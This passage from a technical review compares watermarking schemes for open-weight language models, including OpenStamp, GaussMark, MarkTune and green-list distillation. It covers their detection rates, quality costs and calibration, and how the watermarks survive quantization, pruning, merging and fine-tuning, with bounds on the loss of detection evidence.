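On scientific papers, text from Christ and colleagues' scheme had a perplexity of 28.9 with Llama and 26.3 with Mistral. OpenStamp's perplexity was competitive with that scheme's and lower than that of GaussMark or the distilled green lists. The gap in detection was widest on Python code, where OpenStamp's detector identified 92 percent of Llama's samples and 84 percent of Mistral's, compared with 29 and 19 percent for GaussMark.

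The 0.1 percent false positive rate is uncertain because the main test on news used 500 human texts for comparison, too few to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 precisely. A threshold that flags none of the 500 could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

At its default strength, δ = 1, Bakshi and colleagues' watermark raised perplexity by 15 percent on Olmo-3-7B, 16 percent on phi-4, 21 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 48 percent on the small SmolLM2-1.7B. They describe the loss of quality as minimal, which understates it. Accuracy on three benchmarks did not differ significantly from the base model's, but all three are multiple-choice. None involves writing a solution or a program, where a badly placed green token could do more damage.

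OpenStamp's advantage is clearest on paraphrased text. After another language model paraphrased Llama's texts, detection at a 1 percent false positive rate was 90.7 percent for OpenStamp, 72.4 percent for the scheme of Christ and colleagues, 60.2 percent for distilled green lists and 55.0 percent for GaussMark. Without P, OpenStamp's rate fell to 76.2 percent, so grouping contexts by meaning accounts for most of its lead over the next-best scheme. The gain from P was smaller on Mistral, where it raised detection from 73.2 to 79.1 percent.

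### How much of the gain comes from the detector

The trade-off curves compare whole systems, because each watermark keeps its own test. Bakshi and colleagues also rescored the other methods' texts with the likelihood ratio, again at a 0.1 percent false positive rate:

| Watermark | Model | Detected by its own test | Detected by likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark | Llama-2-7B | 73.7 ± 8.9% | 92.2 ± 1.7% |
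| | Mistral-7B | 34.9 ± 12.1% | 56.6 ± 15.5% |
| Distilled green lists | Llama-2-7B | 96.5 ± 2.3% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 99.6 ± 0.7% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| Christ and colleagues' scheme | Llama-2-7B | 96.6 ± 1.6% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 97.9 ± 1.1% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

With the same detector, random noise on the output biases was as detectable as OpenStamp at these settings. A good part of OpenStamp's advantage therefore comes from its detector rather than its weight changes. Isolating the effect of the weight design would require measuring the whole trade-off curve again, using the likelihood ratio for every method.

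Rescoring the same Llama texts with the likelihood ratio revealed much more evidence than GaussMark's linear test, ψ, had found. The noise may have been too strong for the linear approximation. The likelihood ratio may also do better because it gives more weight to informative texts, which GaussMark's test does not do.

### Why GaussMark's results vary so much

A result of 64.4 ± 27.8 percent could come from, for example, three runs at 33, 74 and 86 percent. All three runs used the same layer and noise scale, so poor tuning could explain a low average but could not by itself explain why the runs differed.

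Generally weak keys probably don't explain this, because they should also have been weak on books and news, where the spread on Llama was only 7.6 and 8.9 points. A key could still happen to work poorly on scientific prose.

The threshold may also contribute to the spread. GaussMark's exact test would use a fixed cut-off of 3.09. If Bakshi and colleagues used the highest score among 500 human texts, chance alone would move the cut-off by about 0.37 from run to run, and the detection rate by roughly 8 to 14 points. That would account for a substantial part of the 27.8-point standard deviation, but not all of it. An estimate from three runs is also very imprecise, and the true standard deviation could easily be half as large.

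Tuning more likely explains the low averages. For Llama, Bakshi and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.04 to the up matrix of block 27, after trying five values between 0.025 and 0.045 for the trade-off curve. For Mistral, they used block 20 and σ = 0.005. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, searched over matrices and chose layer 30 for Llama-2-7B, with noise 1.2 times the typical size of the weights. If that size is about 0.02, as is common in similar models, their σ was about 0.024, well below 0.04.

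Zhao and colleagues detected 71.2 percent of Llama-2-7B's news texts at a perplexity of 6.78, but that result is not directly comparable with these. Both groups used 200-token continuations from the same news collection and measured perplexity with Llama-2-13B. However, Zhao and colleagues prompted the model with 200 tokens of each article, while Bakshi and colleagues used 50. A shorter prompt leaves more continuations open, which probably explains much of the difference between perplexities near 7 and near 13. The false positive rates also differ, since most of the low figures for GaussMark are at a rate of 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

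The detection results mostly agree when compared at the same false positive rate. At the settings that Bakshi and colleagues fixed for their other tests, GaussMark detected 84.6 percent of Llama's news texts and 74.6 percent of Mistral's at a 1 percent false positive rate. Scharff and colleagues followed the original instructions and measured 89.0 percent detection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhao and colleagues' results at false positive rates of 1 and 0.01 percent imply about 63 percent detection at a rate of 0.1 percent.

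The main disagreement is over how much the noise lowers output quality. Zhao and colleagues found GaussMark far easier to detect than the scheme of Christ and colleagues at similar perplexity, but Bakshi and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups used different models and sampling temperatures (0.7 for Qwen, 1.0 for Llama). Zhao and colleagues may also have tuned GaussMark better, since Block co-wrote both GaussMark and MarkTune.

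Bakshi and colleagues neither test nor cite MarkTune, and Zhao and colleagues don't test OpenStamp. GaussMark's weak results in the OpenStamp experiments are therefore little evidence of how MarkTune would perform. We don't yet know whether OpenStamp or MarkTune has the better trade-off curve.

### The loss of exact p-values

GaussMark's score has the same distribution for any text that is independent of the key, but the distribution of OpenStamp's score depends on how predictable the text is. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, the watermark barely changes that token's probability, so the log-ratio is close to 0. Where there are several good choices, unwatermarked text tends to score below 0. A page of unwatermarked boilerplate would therefore score about 0, and the detector in the earlier example, with its threshold of −0.002, could easily flag it as watermarked.

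The threshold therefore depends on the developer's reference texts. Te Lintelo and colleagues measured this effect for their own score, which also compares a text with the base model's predictions. A threshold that gave a 1 percent false positive rate on the base model's own text flagged 4.7 percent of human texts with one model and 2.9 percent with another.

Bakshi and colleagues list the lack of a statistical test as a limitation, since without one a developer can't attach a confidence level to a result. They defend the likelihood ratio by arguing that it uses the full probabilities and so keeps evidence that a count discards. The drop from 100 to 51 percent with the counting test supports their argument. They leave detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

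A developer could probably get exact p-values for OpenStamp with little extra computation by ranking the real seed's score against the scores of 999 dummy seeds. The same method is slow with GaussMark because each dummy key needs its own pass through the model. OpenStamp's seed affects only G, so the detector can reuse the hidden states. For a 200-token text, the 999 extra scores would take about as much arithmetic as one more pass through a 7-billion-weight model. The ranking would also handle boilerplate, because such a text would score about 0 with the dummy seeds too.

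### A designed watermark for mixture-of-experts models

In August 2026, te Lintelo and colleagues published a scheme that trains its weight changes instead of computing them. They argue that earlier weight watermarks reduce quality everywhere because they act on every token. Their scheme places the watermark in three experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The router sends each token to only a few experts, so the watermark affects only part of the text, about 35 percent of positions in two of the models.

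Training pushes the model towards the probabilities of a green-list watermark when the router picks a marked expert, and towards the base model's probabilities otherwise. It changes only small additions to the three experts, which make up at most 0.006 percent of the model's weights.

To test a text, the developer runs it through the watermarked model to find the positions where a marked expert was active. The developer then counts the green tokens that follow, H, and compares this with the number the base model would lead one to expect:

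Z = (H − Σμₜ) / √( Σμₜ(1 − μₜ) )

Here μₜ is the total probability that the base model gives to green tokens at position t. Te Lintelo and colleagues don't convert Z into a p-value, although it looks like a standard normal score, because tokens and routing decisions within a text depend on one another. Instead, they calibrate a threshold on each of four kinds of unwatermarked text and use the strictest: human writing, the base model's output, another model family's output, and the output of a retrained copy of the base model without the watermark. On fresh texts, the average false positive rate was 0.0 percent on OLMoE and 0.3 percent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite for the base model's output, and between 0.4 and 1.3 percent for the other three sources. The rate rose as high as 5.5 percent when the text came from an unwatermarked model that always picks its most likely token, so the four sources don't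 cover every case.

GaussMark has no obvious equivalent in these models, so te Lintelo and colleagues built two versions. One adds noise to the up matrix of every expert in a late layer. The other adds it only to the weights that their own scheme changes. On unmodified models, with 300-token texts and a 1 percent false positive rate, they found:

| Watermark | Detection: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OLMoE | Rise in perplexity | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
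|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained experts | 91.6%, 95.3% | 12.8%, 16.0% | −0.5, −0.2 |
| Distilled green lists | 85.8%, 90.1% | 34.2%, 48.4% | −4.8, −5.8 |
| GaussMark, all experts in a layer | 86.3%, 88.1% | 43.8%, 37.6% | −2.9, −3.3 |
| GaussMark, three experts | 38.7%, 46.3% | 3.9%, 4.6% | −0.1, +0.1 |

The trained watermark clearly beats noise spread over a whole layer. Its advantage over noise in the same three experts is much less certain, because that noise gives weaker detection but also does less harm to output quality. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried six strengths of their watermark before choosing one, but compared it with only one noise level for each GaussMark version.

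By a rough calculation, noise about 1.8 times as strong in the three experts would match the trained watermark's detection on both models. It would raise perplexity by about 13 percent on DeepSeek and 15 percent on OLMoE, almost exactly as much as the trained watermark does. This assumes that the shift in ψ grows in proportion to σ, that the rise in perplexity grows in proportion to σ², and that scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores were spread as widely as GaussMark's were on Qwen, the rise would be closer to 25 percent, and training would have a real advantage. Showing that advantage would require a sweep over σ in those three experts.

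## Whether detection survives changes to the released model, 2025 to 2026

Most detection rates in the earlier sections were measured on models as released, but users of open-weight models often modify them before generating text. A developer who chooses the noise scale by testing only the released model may therefore make the noise too weak for the watermark to be detected after those modifications.

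If a change leaves 70 percent of the average shift in ψ, the developer needs about 1.4 times as much noise at release (1/0.7) to restore the shift. Divergence grows with the square of the noise, so it roughly doubles. If only half the shift survives, restoring it takes twice the noise, which quadruples the divergence.

### The first durability tests

In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues proposed *durability* as a requirement for open-weight watermarks, meaning that the watermark stays detectable in text after common changes to the model's weights. They tested four kinds of change:

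- *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory.
- *Pruning* sets the weights that seem to matter least to zero.
- *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
- *Fine-tuning* continues training on new text. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some matrices.

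They watermarked Llama-2-7B, changed it, and tested 100 news continuations of 200 tokens at a 5 percent false positive rate:

| Change to the watermarked model | GaussMark | Noise on output biases | Distilled green lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (three methods) | 95–97% | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Pruning of 50% of weights (three methods) | 91–97% | – | 98–100% |
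| Merging half and half with the base model | 68% | 93% | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 24% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 66% | 51% | 55% |

Quantization and pruning did little harm to the watermarks. Both aim to keep the model's outputs close to what they were, which also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on web text ruined all three watermarks. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage on news text, the case shown in the table, but none of the watermarks held up when Gloaguen and colleagues tested answers to mathematics problems. The mathematics result matters more in practice, since people who fine-tune a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

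With 100 texts, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Gloaguen and colleagues chose a 5 percent false positive rate partly because the watermarks were too weak for a stricter test, though they consider that rate too high for practical use.

### Merging as a reduction in noise

Merging is the easiest change to predict. Suppose a user merges a GaussMark model, with weights θ + ξ, with the base model, and gives the base model a share t. The result is

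(1 − t)(θ + ξ) + tθ = θ + (1 − t)ξ.

This is a GaussMark model with the same key and less noise. To first order, the shift in ψ falls to 1 − t times its old value. Gloaguen and colleagues detected 99 percent of texts before merging, which corresponds to a shift of 3.97 at their false positive rate. Scaling that shift gives:

| Share of the base model | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
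| 10% | 97% | 97% |
| 30% | 87% | 82% |
| 50% | 63% | 68% |
| 70% | 32% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

The fit is very good for a calculation that uses only the first measurement.

In July 2026, Scharff and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 500 prompts and a 1 percent false positive rate. GaussMark's detection rate started at 89 percent, which corresponds to a shift of 2.33 + 1.23 ≈ 3.55. Halving the noise halves the shift to 1.78, which gives a predicted detection rate of Φ(1.78 − 2.33), or 29 percent, compared with the roughly 34 percent they measured.

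The prediction assumes that the effect on the text is proportional to the noise, that scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that the weights are simply averaged. Both groups instead used SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights. The two methods give nearly the same result when the noise is faint. If the noise were as large as the weights it was added to, SLERP would leave 54 percent of it, compared with 50 percent for plain averaging, and the prediction would rise to 34 percent. Slightly more variation between texts would have the same effect, so the five-point gap is no reason to doubt the theory.

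SLERP also partly explains the better result for noise on the output biases. The base model has no such biases, so SLERP uses a zero vector in their place and treats it as perpendicular to the noise. An equal merge of the two models therefore leaves 71 percent of the noise.

Adding enough noise for detection to survive a half-and-half merge would substantially reduce output quality. For 90 percent power at a 1 percent false positive rate after the merge, the shift has to be 7.2 at release, which takes about 26 nats of divergence per text instead of the 6.5 needed without a merge. In tests by Scharff and colleagues, GaussMark raised the perplexity of generated text from 3.81 to 4.06, or 7 percent. Doubling the noise would raise it by about 29 percent instead, if log-perplexity grows with σ². It might also push the released model past the point where more noise weakens detection.

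Merging with the unmarked base model is a harsh test because most users don't have that model and usually merge models that all descend from the watermarked release. Those models all contain the noise, so averaging them does not dilute it. Scharff and colleagues compared the two kinds of merge at equal shares of the watermarked model, using a green-list watermark and SLERP. In 93 percent of the configurations, detection was lower after merging with the base model than after a two-stage merge of watermarked descendants.

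### Training a watermark to survive merging

Scharff and colleagues also developed a training method that prepares a watermark for merging. They start from ordinary distillation of a green-list watermark. At each training step, their method does the following:

1. It draws a share α at random between 0.1 and 1.
2. It forms a temporary merged model, with a share α of the model in training and the rest from the base model.
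3. It measures how far the merged model's probabilities are from those of the green-list watermark.
4. It updates the model in training to reduce that distance.

The model learns weights that produce the watermark even when only a fraction of the change remains. The effect of plain noise, at least to first order, shrinks in proportion to that fraction.

In a half-and-half merge with the base model, merge-adversarial training raised detection rates for two other sampling-time watermarks from about 7 and 2 percent with ordinary distillation to about 88 and 87 percent, at a 1 percent false positive rate. In a more realistic test, Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model separately on mathematics and on German, then merged the two models. Merge-adversarial training raised detection of the green-list watermark from 35 to 47 percent on English text, from 22 to 70 percent on German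 and from 8 to 53 percent on mathematics.

Merge-adversarial training gives almost no protection against fine-tuning itself. After fine-tuning on mathematics alone, detection on English text was 36.1 percent with the training and 34.9 percent without it.

Scharff and colleagues report no cost to the model's performance before merging, but they are comparing their method with ordinary distillation. Compared with the unwatermarked model, the cost is substantial:

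| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Perplexity of English text | GSM8K score | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked | 3.81 | 85.0% | – |
| Distilled green lists | 5.39 | 82.5% | 98.7% |
| Distilled green lists, merge-adversarial | 5.69 | 81.9% | 98.0% |
| GaussMark | 4.06 | not given | 89.0% |

The merge-adversarial model's perplexity is 49 percent above the unwatermarked model's, and most of that increase comes from the distilled watermark rather than the preparation for merging. On French text, merge-adversarial training gave lower perplexity than ordinary distillation. Scharff and colleagues found a more worrying difference when they tested a change made after release, fine-tuning both watermarked models on French. The merge-adversarial model then scored 54.4 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the ordinarily distilled model scored 60.9 percent.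 That gap is too large to be sampling error on a test of about 14,000 questions, but each figure comes from a single training run.

Nobody has yet adapted the method to GaussMark. Scharff and colleagues say this would require backpropagating through the detector. MarkTune's training might avoid this, because it uses ψ only as a reward for finished texts. A developer could have a temporarily merged model write the texts and reward high scores, but nobody has tested this.

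### Why fine-tuning erases the noise

Noise makes a model slightly worse at predicting human text, so training on human text tends to undo the noise's effect. Zhao and colleagues saw this when, as a control, they trained a strongly noised GaussMark model without rewarding ψ. Detection fell from 97.0 to 88.8 percent within the first 200 steps, while perplexity began to recover.

The removal theorem of Christ and colleagues offers little reassurance here because it assumes the attacker knows nothing useful about the noise's direction, and ordinary training text indirectly supplies such information. The same effect would help anyone trying to remove the watermark deliberately, although without the key they could not check whether they had succeeded.

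Fine-tuning can make the watermark harder to detect in text even when it leaves the marked weights unchanged. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with noisy output biases on web text, using LoRA additions that changed only the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text. The noise in the biases stayed the same, so an owner who could inspect the weights would still find it at full strength. But detection in text fell to 94 percent after 500 steps and 62 percent after 2,500, because the attention matrices had changed to compensate for the noise.

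### Stronger at the start or slower to fade

One watermark may be detected more often than another after fine-tuning because it started stronger or because it faded more slowly, and detection rates alone may not show which. On Qwen's news texts, the detection rate starts at 96.4 percent for MarkTune and 78.8 percent for GaussMark, which correspond to shifts of about 4.1 and 3.1. If fine-tuning removed 40 percent of each shift, the rates would fall to about 56 and 33 percent. MarkTune would still be detected far more often, even though both watermarks had faded by the same proportion.

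Zhao and colleagues compared MarkTune, GaussMark and distilled green lists over 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text. MarkTune alone kept substantial detection power to the end. They attribute this to MarkTune's strong initial signal and claim only that its detection rate doesn't fall faster than the others'. This limited claim is still useful because MarkTune's signal depends on many small trained changes that further training might have undone quickly.

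Te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked mixture-of-experts models for 1,000 steps. Detection of their own trained watermark fell to between 60.4 and 65.5 percent, while detection of their GaussMark variant fell to 38.5 and 37.2 percent on the two models they compared. Detection of their own watermark was already higher before fine-tuning, at 91.6 and 95.3 percent, which accounts for part of the final gap.

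OpenStamp's tests have a related problem, because its detection rate started at nearly 100 percent, too high to show how much the watermark could weaken and still be detected reliably. A watermark just strong enough to be detected 99.9 percent of the time has almost the same detection rate as one twice as strong, until both weaken. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens of web text. Every watermark weakened, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect.

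Bakshi and colleagues also trained the watermarked models to follow instructions, then tested two kinds of text at a 1 percent false positive rate:

| Watermark in Llama-2-7B | News continuations | Responses to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| Noise on output biases | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled green lists | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |

GaussMark detected 84.6 percent of news texts before this training, so it lost only about 8 percent of its shift there. The much lower rates on instructions match the earlier finding that watermarks fade most on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. Some of the drop may also occur because the responses are more predictable than news.

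Longer embedding might make the watermark fade more slowly. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into the small model GPT-2 with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. At a 1 percent false positive rate, detection started at 99 percent or more for both versions. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, it fell to 63 percent for the longer-trained version and 47 percent for the other. Because both starting rates were near the maximum, the two watermarks could have differed in initial strength without the rates showing it. The benefit of longer embedding also levelled off, and a separate test found the best durability after about 1.4 billion tokens.

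### MarkTune after quantization, pruning and merging

MarkTune seems to be more fragile under compression than plain noise. Zhao and colleagues measured the following on Qwen3-4B-Base, where the last column assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1:

| Change | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Perplexity | Share of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 5.04 | 100% |
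| Quantization to 8 bits | 75.4% | 5.27 | 73% |
| Pruning of 20% of weights | 83.8% | 5.49 | 80% |
| Merging half and half with the base model | 58.4% | 5.18 | 62% |

After merging, the detection rate was higher than the roughly 40 percent that the halving rule predicts. Variation between texts could explain some of the difference. Halving the changes from training may also leave more than half of the signal, because their effect may not be proportional to their size.

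MarkTune's 21-point loss in detection rate under 8-bit quantization is harder to explain. At the same precision, Bakshi and colleagues found that plain GaussMark's rate fell from 84.6 to 84.2 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 74.6 to 70.4 percent on Mistral-7B, while OpenStamp's was 100 percent on both quantized models. MarkTune's small trained changes may be more sensitive to rounding than GaussMark's large noise, or the Qwen model it was tested on may quantize badly. Testing plain GaussMark on a quantized Qwen model would help separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

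### Exact bounds on the change in evidence

These tests cover particular changes, and a user may make others. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, released in November 2026, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) derive limits on how much any change can reduce the average evidence per token that OpenStamp's likelihood-ratio detector collects.

At each position, the watermark adds a shift d to the tokens' logits, and the user's modification adds a further shift r. The *span* of a shift is its largest value minus its smallest, across the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every token has a span of zero and no effect. The average evidence per token changes by at most

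span(d) · tanh( span(r)/4 ).

This limit depends only on the two spans. A tighter version also uses every token's probability and score, and gives the exact worst case for a modification of a given span.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the base model and the watermark raises the logit of one by 1. The watermarked model picks that token 73 percent of the time, and the average evidence is 0.111 nats. A user's modification then lowers the same token's logit by 0.5 and its probability to 62 percent. The average evidence drops by 0.109 nats, to nearly zero. The largest drop possible under the formula is 0.124 nats, so this modification is close to the worst possible for its span.

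Real modifications are much larger but mostly point in harmless directions. Shekhar and colleagues calculated that a span of only about 0.4 could halve the evidence in the worst case. The actual spans averaged between 1.07 and 10.42, yet quantization and pruning barely reduced detection in 64-token texts:

| Change to the OpenStamp model | Llama-2-7B: span, detection | Mistral-7B: span, detection |
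|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 94.8% | 0, 85.4% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 1.78, 94.8% | 1.07, 86.0% |
| Pruning of 30% of weights | 7.91, 90.8% | 4.42, 85.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 10.42, 28.8% | 9.03, 11.6% |

Pruning and fine-tuning had fairly similar spans on Llama, but only fine-tuning destroyed most of the detection power, because the two changes differed in direction. To first order, the change in average evidence equals the covariance of d and r under the watermarked model's probabilities. This covariance is negative when the modification lowers the probabilities of tokens that the watermark raised. For fine-tuning, the predicted loss was 0.216 nats per token on Llama and 0.182 on Mistral, and the measured losses were 0.211 and 0.167. The LoRA additions left OpenStamp's marked output layer unchanged, so here too other weights compensated for a watermark that was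 still in place.

The detection rates after fine-tuning partly reflect a strict threshold. The threshold guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1 percent on the base model's text, but it flagged none of 500 such texts. The scores still separated watermarked from base-model text fairly well. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with an actual false positive rate of 1 percent would detect roughly 67 percent of Llama's watermarked texts and 40 percent of Mistral's.

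Shekhar and colleagues also combine the per-token limits into a guaranteed upper bound on the share of watermarked texts that the detector misses. The bound was 100 percent in all eight cases, even for the two unmodified models, so it is valid but not useful.

The per-token limits could also apply to random noise. Shekhar and colleagues require a detector that compares the base and watermarked models' next-token probabilities, and a limit on the modification's span that is known in advance. The first condition is easy to meet because a developer can test GaussMark text with a likelihood ratio. The second is difficult for any watermark because the developer usually doesn't have the user's modified model and can't measure the modification's span.

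The limits don't directly cover GaussMark's statistic, which divides by the gradient's length over the whole text. The covariance formula should still describe the numerator to first order, since ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the linear approximation to the same log-likelihood ratio. The worst-case limits would probably be looser for noise than for OpenStamp, whose logit shifts lie roughly between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise on 32,000 output biases with σ = 0.6 spans about 5, so the simple formula would allow about five times as much loss of evidence for the same modification.
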